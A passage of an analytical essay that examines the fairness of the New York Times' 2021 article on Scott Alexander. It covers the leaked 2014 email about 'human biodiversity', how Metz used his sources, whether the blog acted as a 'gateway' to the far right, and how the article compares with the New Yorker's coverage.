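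Metz defended the wording as true and hinted that the implication was too, but he did not explain how a post about basic income supported it. His unpublished reporting may have given him good reason to believe it, but his readers had only the two posts. He should have used any better evidence he could print. Without it, he was leading readers to a conclusion that he was not prepared to state.

### The 2014 email

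Better evidence came out soon after the article, when Topher Brennan, who described himself as a "vague internet acquaintance" of Alexander's, posted screenshots of an email dated 20 February 2014. In it, Alexander apparently explained why he spent time reading neoreactionaries and listed things they had got right. The list began with HBD, or "human biodiversity", a label used by people who hold that genes explain average differences between racial groups in traits such as intelligence. He called it "probably partially correct or at least very non-provably not-correct". He asked Brennan never to tell anyone he had said this, and wrote that otherwise he would probably leave the internet forever or seek "some sort of horrible revenge".

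In an explanation that Korman reproduces, Brennan said he was publishing the email because Alexander was accusing Metz of dishonesty and many people were using the accusation to smear Metz. Alexander's defenders complained that the article might lead readers to infer that he was more sympathetic to the far right than he admitted, but Brennan wrote that "the inference is correct."

The technology journalist Eric Newcomer asked Brennan and Alexander about the email for *Weekend reading*. Brennan had deleted the screenshots by then, but replied that they were "100% real". Alexander said he did not want to contribute to more articles about himself. When Newcomer asked whether he had said anything about the email, he answered, "No." The philosopher David Thorstad later offered Alexander another chance to comment, but he declined. Thorstad also asked publicly for any credible denial and found none.

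Korman quotes the writer Kiera Havens as saying that Alexander posted a categorical denial on another of his websites. Korman does not reproduce its wording, and the denial fits poorly with Alexander's answer to Newcomer. The email is probably genuine, though Alexander has never confirmed it.

The email is evidence about what Alexander believed, but there is no sign that Metz had seen it when he wrote the passage. Brennan released it because of the reaction to the article, and Metz did not bring it up when ZMD challenged him three years later.

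The links in Alexander's email make it very hard to argue that by HBD he meant something more innocent than racial differences in intelligence. The pseudonymous writer segyges followed them in *The Scott Alexander Email*. One led to a long blog post arguing that the gap in intelligence between Black and white Americans is probably highly heritable. Another led to a post about a survey of intelligence researchers, which included a question about the sources of the same gap.

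segyges is less convincing on the rest of the email. He counts belief in white supremacy among the ideas Alexander wanted to spread. Alexander had also mentioned, in passing, a neoreactionary theory of why modern poetry is so bad, and segyges suggests that he may be blaming the admission of Black students to universities. Nothing in the email supports either reading. Alexander wrote that neoreactionaries produced "a vast stream of garbage with occasional nuggets of absolute gold", that it would be "stupid" to become one, and that he wanted them to drop their talk of monarchy and feudalism. But he listed HBD among the important things he had learned from them, and he said that he wanted to spread the good parts of their thought.

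### Thorstad's reading and the objections

Thorstad, who writes a blog critical of effective altruism, published the fullest case against Alexander on this subject in October 2024. He quoted the email in full, drew six conclusions from it, and used it with other posts and comments to argue that Alexander had long been sympathetic to HBD. He acknowledged that Alexander had written one of the best-known rebuttals of neoreaction, but said that a person can oppose some racist ideas while holding others.

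Evan Gaensbauer (2024) shared the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Human Biodiversity (Part 4)*, and readers there argued about how fairly Thorstad had used his sources. For example, Thorstad had reported that Alexander would make Murray "welfare czar". One commenter pointed out that Alexander was answering a reader who had asked what he would do if he woke up as Donald Trump on inauguration day. Alexander's imaginary cabinet also had Bernie Sanders at the Department of Labor and Satoshi Nakamoto at the Treasury. David Mathers, a long-time reader of Alexander's, accepted that the list was mostly a joke but thought the names still matched Alexander's leanings.

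Another commenter complained that Thorstad never argued that Alexander's claims were false, but Thorstad was trying to show what Alexander believed, not to settle a dispute about genetics. Elsewhere, readers objected that Thorstad had put too much weight on a private email whose context nobody knew, and had treated praise for a few neoreactionary ideas as praise for the whole movement. These objections weaken parts of Thorstad's case, but they do much less to explain away the sentence about HBD.

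### What Alexander has published since

A 2014 email cannot show what Alexander believed in 2021 or believes now. He has since said more under his own name, but has not set out his position at length. Mathers noted that Alexander put "moderate probability" on some HBD views in a review of a book by the political writer Richard Hanania. Mathers thought this was not very different from the email.

On 15 January 2025 Alexander published a post about Richard Lynn, who had tried to estimate the average IQ of every country, with results ranging from 60 for Malawi to 108 for Singapore. In the opening, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) reproduces, Alexander mentioned Lynn's racist opinions and his reliance on tests given to unrepresentative groups. He then argued that people could accept very low estimates for African countries without being racist or defying common sense. The archive index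 *Lynn* quotes him as calling the data "in some sense, reason for optimism".

The optimism makes sense only if the scores are low because of bad conditions, which can improve. In a follow-up, *Highlights From The Comments On Lynn And IQ*, Alexander agreed that lack of schooling was the most important factor he had left out. He had added it to the original post ten minutes after publication, when commenters reminded him. The Lynn post therefore points more towards environmental causes for the gaps between countries, and is poor evidence that he attributes them to genes. It does show that he was still willing to defend figures that many people consider racist.

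Scientists have not established that genes explain racial gaps in test scores. In Vox's *Charles Murray is once again peddling junk science about race and IQ* (2017), the psychologists Eric Turkheimer, Kathryn Paige Harden and Richard Nisbett called that conclusion "unwarranted". If the email is genuine, Alexander thought in 2014 that genes probably explained part of the gap, and the Hanania review suggests that he still took the idea seriously years later. That is fairly close to Murray's position, which also allows for other causes. Metz's implication was therefore probably true of Alexander in 2014, and at least partly true later.

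### Does a true conclusion excuse weak evidence?

Mathers thought the article had not misled anyone. He said it gave readers the impression that Alexander was highly sceptical of feminism and social justice, that his followers included white nationalists, and that he was sympathetic to the view that Black people are genetically less intelligent. Mathers believed all this was true and fairly obvious to anyone who had followed the blog closely, as he had. He criticised the many people who had called the article a smear before checking.

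This argument is not merely partisan. A reporter has to reduce months of interviews to a few lines, and most readers want to know what a person is like rather than check the evidence. Someone who trusted the article in February 2021 may have had a more accurate idea of Alexander's views than someone who trusted his reply. Alexander called the suggestion that he agreed with Murray about race "a weirdly brazen type of falsehood", which most readers would take as a denial. But he never said what he thought about race and intelligence. Unless he had changed his mind since 2014, his statement misled readers in much the same way as the passage he complained about.

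Metz's critics object to his method. As Aaronson read the article, he kept muttering that "you could make anything sound shady with this exact same rhetorical toolkit". A politician could support Murray's plan for a basic income and give a speech condemning Murray's beliefs about Black people. Both of Metz's sentences would be true of this politician, and readers would still suspect the politician of sharing those beliefs. Metz's passage would read the same whether or not the suspicion was correct, so it gives readers no reason to believe the suspicion.

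An unstated accusation is also hard to answer. If Metz had written that Alexander thought racial gaps in intelligence were partly genetic, he would have needed to show his evidence and ask Alexander about it, and readers could have judged the reply. The passage is bad reporting even if its implication is true. Mathers's argument is compatible with this, since he left open whether the article had created its impression "in a fair way". Alexander's defenders were wrong to conclude from the weakness of Metz's evidence that there was nothing to find.

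### Feminists, women in tech, Nick Land and Peter Thiel

Metz also wrote that Alexander had described some feminists as "something close to Voldemort", the villain of the *Harry Potter* books. Alexander replied that he had made the comparison in 2014 about a specific group, whom he accused of bullying people until they were traumatised and suicidal. He said he thought many other feminists were great. Aaronson named the writer Amanda Marcotte as one of the targets of the comparison. By 2017, Alexander had crossed out the line and added a request that people stop taking it out of context.

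This line is fairer than the Murray passage. Metz wrote "some feminists", and Alexander's defence is that he meant only some. Readers would infer that Alexander could be very hostile to feminists he disagreed with, and the post is direct evidence of that. Reporters do not have to ignore a sentence because its author crossed it out, but Metz should have mentioned that Alexander had withdrawn this one and what had provoked it.

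The passage on women in tech has a more basic problem because it makes a false claim about the memo for which Google fired the engineer James Damore in 2017. Metz connected the memo to one of Alexander's posts about gender imbalances, and wrote that Damore had attributed the shortage of women in technical jobs to biological differences, "not anything else". Reason pointed out that Damore had hedged this claim throughout the memo, with phrases such as "may in part explain". Aaronson was therefore wrong to say that the article contained no false statements.

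Metz supported the link by citing a Reddit user who had noticed similarities between the memo and the blog. That may show some resemblance, but misdescribing the memo also makes Alexander's views look more extreme. Alexander replied that he had written about studies finding that women lose interest in technology by high school, where he said computer science classes were about 80 per cent male, and that he had found "no average gender difference in ability". His reply addresses the suggestion that he thinks women are less capable, but leaves open how far he attributes the difference in interest to biology, the subject of Damore's memo.

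The article also mentioned that Slate Star Codex had linked to the blog of Nick Land, a British philosopher whose writings on race and intelligence white nationalists had embraced. Aaronson replied that the link dated from a time when Land was mainly known for strange writings on AI and philosophy, before he became a neoreactionary. But Land had already published his neoreactionary essay "The Dark Enlightenment" in 2012, the year before Alexander started Slate Star Codex. Still, a link in a sidebar is weak evidence of agreement. The 2014 email suggests Alexander more likely included it because he read neoreactionaries for the occasional idea he thought valuable and wanted others to find those ideas too.

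Alexander treated the suggestion that he had ties to Peter Thiel and other right-wing figures in Silicon Valley as a joke about degrees of separation. He said that a friend of his knew Thiel, and that he himself had once exchanged about two sentences with Thiel at a party. He had never met the other figures in the article, though he had written a 30,000-word condemnation of one and received a sympathetic email about the article from another. He added that he was a Democrat who had voted for Joe Biden and, as far as he remembered, for Elizabeth Warren in the primary.

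This is a good answer on Thiel, because a brief meeting at a party shows nothing about anyone's politics. Newcomer thought Alexander was closer to Balaji Srinivasan than the joke suggests. In his first post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander mentioned an email in which Srinivasan offered him "very creative suggestions" for dealing with journalists. Alexander joked that he might not be able to use them while the Geneva Convention was in force, and called Srinivasan's campaign against the press something between "endearing and terrifying". Newcomer saw this as typical of how Alexander stayed close to such people while claiming to keep his distance. The exchange shows friendly contact, but it concerned a fight with the Times, and Alexander was making fun of the advice.

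## How sources were used, and why the article took the form it did

Three people whom Metz quoted or consulted later objected to how he had used their help. The most detailed dispute concerns Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox. Metz wrote that he had assured her he would report on the blog "with rigor and fairness", but that "she felt that discussing both critics and supporters could be unfair". By his summary, she thought he needed to "somehow prove statistically which side was right". From this account, most readers would take Piper for a partisan who did not want the critics heard.

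The blogger Zack M. Davis asked Piper about this for his 2024 interview with Metz and printed her account. She remembered telling Metz that she disliked "both sides" journalism, in which a reporter finds one person with each opinion and goes no further, and that a journalist's duty was to work out the truth. They had been discussing whether Slate Star Codex was a "gateway" into right-wing extremism, and she suggested that he check this against the blog's annual reader survey, surveys of other populations, or traffic to right-wing websites.

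The two versions have much in common. "Prove statistically" is a sour but recognisable summary of advice to look at survey data. The line about unfairness is worse, because Piper objected to quoting two sides instead of checking the facts, and Metz turned this into an objection to quoting both sides at all. His summary also omits what the sides disagreed about, which was the factual claim that a blog was turning people into extremists. Readers who knew this would probably have found Piper's advice sensible.

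Metz replied that Piper had approved the wording. In 2024 he said he had checked everything with her and that she objected only after publication. In October 2025 he told Davis that he had read her exactly what the sentence would say and "She said yes." He thought she had been "clearly under pressure" afterwards, but did not say from whom. Davis answered that people sometimes agree to a sentence in conversation and realise only later that it isn't what they meant. Piper's 2024 statement describes her advice to Metz but does not mention the fact-check, so it neither confirms nor contradicts his account.

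If Piper did say yes, Metz took a precaution that many reporters skip, and it is hard to argue that he knowingly distorted her words. The sentence could still mislead, because someone who hears a line read aloud can agree that it is roughly what she said without realising how it will look beside the rest of the article. Metz also told Davis that he had spoken with Piper several times without Davis knowing, but he has not said what in those conversations supports his paraphrase.

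### Friedman's quotations and Aaronson's help

In a comment under Greer's essay in The Scholar's Stage, David Friedman complained that Metz had "sandwiched" the line about white supremacists and neo-fascists between two of Friedman's quotes, so that a careless reader would assume it paraphrased something Friedman had said. Friedman did not deny that such people had commented on the blog. But the placement matters, because readers are more likely to believe an unflattering description of a community when it seems to come from one of its regulars.

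The line also doesn't indicate how many neo-fascist commenters the blog had, since "included" would be accurate for three or three hundred. Greer recalled more feminists in the comment threads than there ever were neoreactionaries, though he gave no count either. Friedman thought Metz had put in too many positive things for the article to be a hit piece in the strong sense, but that it was designed to make Alexander look worse than Metz's evidence justified.

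Aaronson did not think the article had been unfair to him personally, although it introduced him as a professor who had stayed in a rationalist group house, where he had spent about two nights with his wife and children. He was frustrated that his help had achieved so little. He had taken Metz's calls and emails morning and night, sometimes at the playground with his children, and had suggested people to interview. He then spent just as long urging them to talk, and a few were livid that he had given a reporter their email addresses. After publication he listed fourteen objections to the article and said he had raised every one with Metz beforehand, which, if true, means Metz chose to leave them out.

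The most important omission is the pandemic. Metz had told both Aaronson and Alexander that the rationalists' early warnings about Covid-19 were part of why he wanted to write about them. Aaronson credited Piper, Jacob Falkovich and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, among others, with recognising the danger in early 2020. He thought rationalists were later right about masks, airborne transmission, faster-spreading variants and the urgency of vaccination, while health authorities and much of the press lagged behind.

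Reporters often drop the idea they started with, and by February 2021 an article about who had recommended masks a year earlier would have felt stale. But Metz was writing about people who trust their own reasoning over conventional opinion, and about the consequences that habit can have. The pandemic was a recent and important case in which it had good results. By leaving it out, he withheld evidence that would have complicated his argument and that he could have included in a sentence or two.

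Some of Aaronson's other objections are minor. For instance, he disliked the quotation marks around "Bayesian reasoning", but newspapers often mark unfamiliar terms that way. He had a better point about Alexander's prose. Metz called the blog "astoundingly verbose" but never quoted even a few consecutive sentences from it, so readers could not see why so many people liked it. Aaronson at first said he would talk to Metz again, but changed his mind after his commenters argued with him.

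### Was the blog a gateway to the far right?

Piper's advice was about what Aaronson took to be the article's central thesis, that rationalism is a "gateway drug" to dangerous beliefs. He joked that this was entirely correct, since if you teach people to think for themselves, some will think bad things. The serious version of the claim is that reading the blog or joining the community leads some people to adopt far-right views they would not otherwise have held.

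Alexander's critics mostly base their case on what he wrote. Elizabeth Sandifer published an essay a week after the article with the subtitle "How to Kill People with Bad Writing". She begins with Alexander's origins in the LessWrong community, which she says consists almost entirely of hobbyists. Korman's post on his blog, Miniver, presents her criticisms as the core of the case. Korman also argues that Alexander's style makes his writing seem more intellectually serious than close reading shows it to be, and that he "carries water for far right ideas". On this view, Alexander's reputation for moderation makes him dangerous, because a reader who would ignore an open extremist might listen to a thoughtful psychiatrist.

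The 2014 email gives this argument some support because, if genuine, it shows that Alexander hoped to spread the neoreactionary ideas he valued. But neither the email nor a closer reading of his posts can show whether his readers changed their minds.

The surveys Piper recommended were easy to get. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Survey Results 2019* reports 8,171 respondents, and *SSC Survey Results 2020* reports 8,043. In 2019, 7,000 respondents let Alexander publish their answers for anyone to download. A Twitter user downloaded the 2020 data and investigated politics and mental illness, so Metz or a colleague could have examined readers' politics the same way.

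In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025*, Alexander reported that the share of readers with a favourable view of Donald Trump (4 or 5 on a five-point scale) had risen in a year from 4.3 per cent to "a whopping 7.4%". That is very hard to reconcile with a mainly right-wing readership, but the gateway claim does not require one. If 7.4 per cent of the 8,043 people who answered in 2020 had liked Trump, that would have been about 600 people, and a blog that radicalised even a fraction of them would be worth an article. Trump's popularity is also a poor measure of the views that worried Metz, since someone can believe in racial hierarchy or monarchy and still despise Trump.

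No single survey of this kind could show whether the blog changed its readers' views. Suppose that 5 per cent of readers hold far-right views. They may all have held those views before they found the blog, or they may all have adopted them because of it. Or 10 per cent may have arrived with far-right views, and half of them gave those views up because of the blog. The survey result would be the same in all three cases, although the blog was harmless in the first, harmful in the second and beneficial in the third.

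The respondents also chose to read the blog and fill in a long questionnaire, so the results leave out anyone who had left in disgust or moved on to something more extreme. Piper's other suggestions have similar limits. A comparison with other populations could show that the blog's readers were unusual, but not that the blog had made them so. Traffic data could show that people visited both Slate Star Codex and far-right sites without showing which had influenced them.

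Some of the blog's own survey questions come closer to showing whether it changed its readers. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Survey 2017 Results* lists questions about how long people had been reading and where they stood politically. If the blog pushed readers to the right, long-standing readers should be further right than newcomers of the same age and background, but the same pattern would appear if left-wing readers stopped reading sooner. Another Slate Star Codex questionnaire asked whether reading the blog had been a major contributor to various changes in people's lives. That addresses cause directly, but it relies on people knowing why they changed.

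To test properly whether Slate Star Codex drew readers to the far right, researchers would record people's views when they started reading it, ask them again a few years later, and compare them with similar people who had started reading a different blog. Better still, they would encourage a randomly chosen group to read it and leave the others alone. A newspaper could hardly have done this for one article, but Metz could have looked for people who said the blog had drawn them to the far right and reported how many he found.

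The same standard applies to the claim that the blog led readers away from extremism. Aaronson said that rationalism could be an "off-ramp" from extremism because it shows people how to conclude that mainstream sources are wrong about one thing without accepting a whole conspiracy theory. He also said that Alexander had dissuaded some readers from voting for Trump by treating right-wing opinions with unusual charity. This is plausible, but Aaronson did not say how many readers or how he knew. He had discussed it with Metz many times, but the article left it out. If the claim that the blog led readers toward extremism deserved space without proof, this one did too.

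Elizabeth Spiers's *My New Band Is* gives a reason to doubt that either effect was large. It defends the Times but also says that ideological shifts are rare. Spiers, who co-founded the website Gawker and now works for a political persuasion firm, has found it nearly impossible to change someone's whole outlook within one election cycle. Her own move from Southern conservatism to progressive politics took years and owed as much to events in her life as to reading. That makes it unlikely that Slate Star Codex converted readers en masse, though a regular reader could have followed it for seven years.

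Metz seems to have treated the gateway claim mainly as an opinion that deserved a hearing. In 2024 he told ZMD that some people thought it safe to explore ideas like Murray's, that others saw "a slippery slope", and that both positions were valid. He said his job was to give everyone's point of view a forum. That is a reasonable way to report a disagreement about values, but it works badly for a claim about what a blog does to its readers, because quoting each side doesn't help the public judge whether the claim is true. Piper was right about this, even though the survey she recommended could not have answered the question.

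### Retaliation, a ready-made frame or a reaction to the backlash

Alexander thought the article was punishment. He wrote in his statement that people "in the know" had warned him that the Times would publish something as negative as possible about him once it had an excuse, because he had embarrassed the paper. He suspected Metz had not wanted to write it and had given in to pressure, and asked readers not to cause Metz trouble. He did not say who had warned him or why he suspected Metz was unwilling.

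The timing fits his theory, since the article appeared about three weeks after he started blogging again. A change in the reporting, which he had described in "Still Alive", also fits. He wrote that the Times had at first asked sympathetic people mostly sympathetic questions, but that after he deleted the blog, it turned to people who hated him and asked leading questions about bad things he might have done. His contacts in the news industry had told him that this was not necessarily sinister, because reporters might wonder what he was hiding. He accepted then that the article had not begun as a hit piece. His main new evidence for revenge, apart from the anonymous warnings, was the article itself.

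Spiers thought that only people inside a small bubble could believe in such a plot. Most people at the Times had never heard of the blog, she wrote, and the reporter was probably busy with six other stories. In seventeen years in journalism, she had only once seen anyone assign an article with the explicit aim of making it negative, a tiny gossip item at a Murdoch tabloid. When she edited The New York Observer, its owner, Jared Kushner, tried to talk her into hit pieces and she refused. She thought he confused negative coverage with malicious coverage, and that Alexander's supporters were making the same mistake.

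Spiers is convincing about how newspapers normally work, but the circumstances of this article were unusual. After the abuse, the petition and the argument among the paper's own staff, it is hard to believe that nobody there was thinking about Alexander. Her story about Kushner also shows that powerful people sometimes ask for hit pieces, and that it can take an editor's refusal to stop one.

Greer also rejected the revenge theory. In The Scholar's Stage he blamed framing, the need to reduce a complicated subject to one simple story. Reporters do this when they decide what to investigate and again when they decide what fits on the page, and he saw a problem when they choose the frame in advance. He quoted Michael Cieply, a former film editor at the Times, who recalled that reporters there scrambled to match their stories to what staff called "the narrative", sometimes planned a year ahead.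 Greer thought that by 2021 the paper's narrative was about the people and ideas behind racial and gender inequality. In his view, a reporter with very different assumptions, little time and a superficial understanding of the community was enough to explain the article.

This theory, unlike revenge, explains why Aaronson's hours of explanation had so little effect. Facts about masks or charity had no place in a story about Silicon Valley and the far right. The theory also fits Boing Boing's judgement that the Times had tried to combine two good stories, one about the far right in tech and one about Alexander, and "lost sight of both".

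But Greer is less persuasive about time. More than eight months passed between Metz's first interviews and publication, and people who knew the community well were available to guide him for as long as he wanted. Cieply was describing a different desk, which he had joined in 2004. Some evidence closer to Metz's own work comes from Matthew Yglesias, who wrote in 2022 that the Times had decided a few years earlier to cover tech in a way that was "highly oppositional at all times and occasionally unfair". When Davis asked how this had affected him, Metz answered that Yglesias had not been there and that newspapers have always had to choose what to cover. He did not describe such a policy or clearly deny that there was one.

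Wilkinson offered a more sympathetic explanation, which he admitted was speculation. He suggested that the uproar had made Metz want to know what caused it. A reporter would naturally look for whatever Alexander might not want his patients and employer to read, and would find the posts about feminism, race and neoreaction. On this account, Metz could have chosen the most contentious material without holding a grudge, because it seemed to explain why Alexander had deleted the blog.

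Metz told ZMD that he now understood how much privacy meant to the community, but that "I had to go through that whole experience to completely get it." That fits Wilkinson's view of what Metz was looking for. The article's wording fits it less well. Metz wrote that when he approached Alexander to discuss the blog, "it vanished". Aaronson complained that this would suit a conman dodging questions better than a psychiatrist who had immediately told the public why he was deleting his work. A reporter who wanted to explain the uproar would have had good reason to give Alexander's explanation more prominence. Even if Wilkinson is right, Metz still needed evidence for what he implied.

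The three explanations are partly compatible, and all of them fit a friendly start and a harsher finish. The paper's internal records could distinguish between them. If a draft from June 2020 already concentrated on race and the far right, that framing came before the backlash. If the early draft was about the pandemic and Metz's notes from July are full of questions about why Alexander deleted the blog, Wilkinson is probably right. Showing retaliation would require more, such as a message from an editor asking for a tougher article without new reporting to justify it. The date when Metz and Piper discussed the gateway claim would also help, because a conversation before the deletion would show that he was already pursuing that idea.

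On the public evidence, the backlash probably turned Metz's attention to the contentious posts, and the paper's interest in tech's links to the far right gave him a story to fit them into. Retaliation is the least supported explanation, and nothing in the article requires it, since reporters can leave out favourable facts and imply too much without wanting to hurt anyone.

### The New Yorker's article

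Gideon Lewis-Kraus's New Yorker article of July 2020 covered the same blog and the same quarrel and criticised the community, but it met a very different reception. The next day, the blogger M. C. de Marco wrote in *Scooped* that responses were mostly positive among Slate Star Codex readers on Reddit and more mixed on the technology forum Hacker News. Aaronson preferred Lewis-Kraus's article to the Times one, partly because it quoted Alexander for more than a few words at a time. Greer wrote that most of the blog's readers disagreed with parts of the article but accepted it as fair, and he thought its criticisms were effective because Lewis-Kraus had researched the subject well.

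Greer considered this the best evidence that Metz and his editors had committed something close to malpractice. It at least counters the suggestion that Alexander's supporters would have attacked anything short of praise. It also shows that a frame need not ruin an article, since Lewis-Kraus also had one, a war between Silicon Valley and the media.

The comparison is not entirely fair to Metz. Lewis-Kraus was writing a long magazine article, whereas Spiers thought the relative brevity of the Times article had led to oversimplification. Lewis-Kraus also left out Alexander's surname, which removed the main cause of anger. And a community's approval is an imperfect test of accuracy, because people tend to find an article fair when it omits what they least want to see in print.

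When ZMD told Metz that people in the community had found The New Yorker much fairer than the Times, he replied that he "didn't think The New Yorker was fair to my point of view", but did not explain what it had got wrong. Lewis-Kraus, who had until recently written for the Times's magazine, had defended the paper against the most serious accusation, calling it "ludicrous" to think that anyone there would order a reporter to take down a niche blogger. Metz's complaint was nevertheless much like the one that Alexander's readers made about him.
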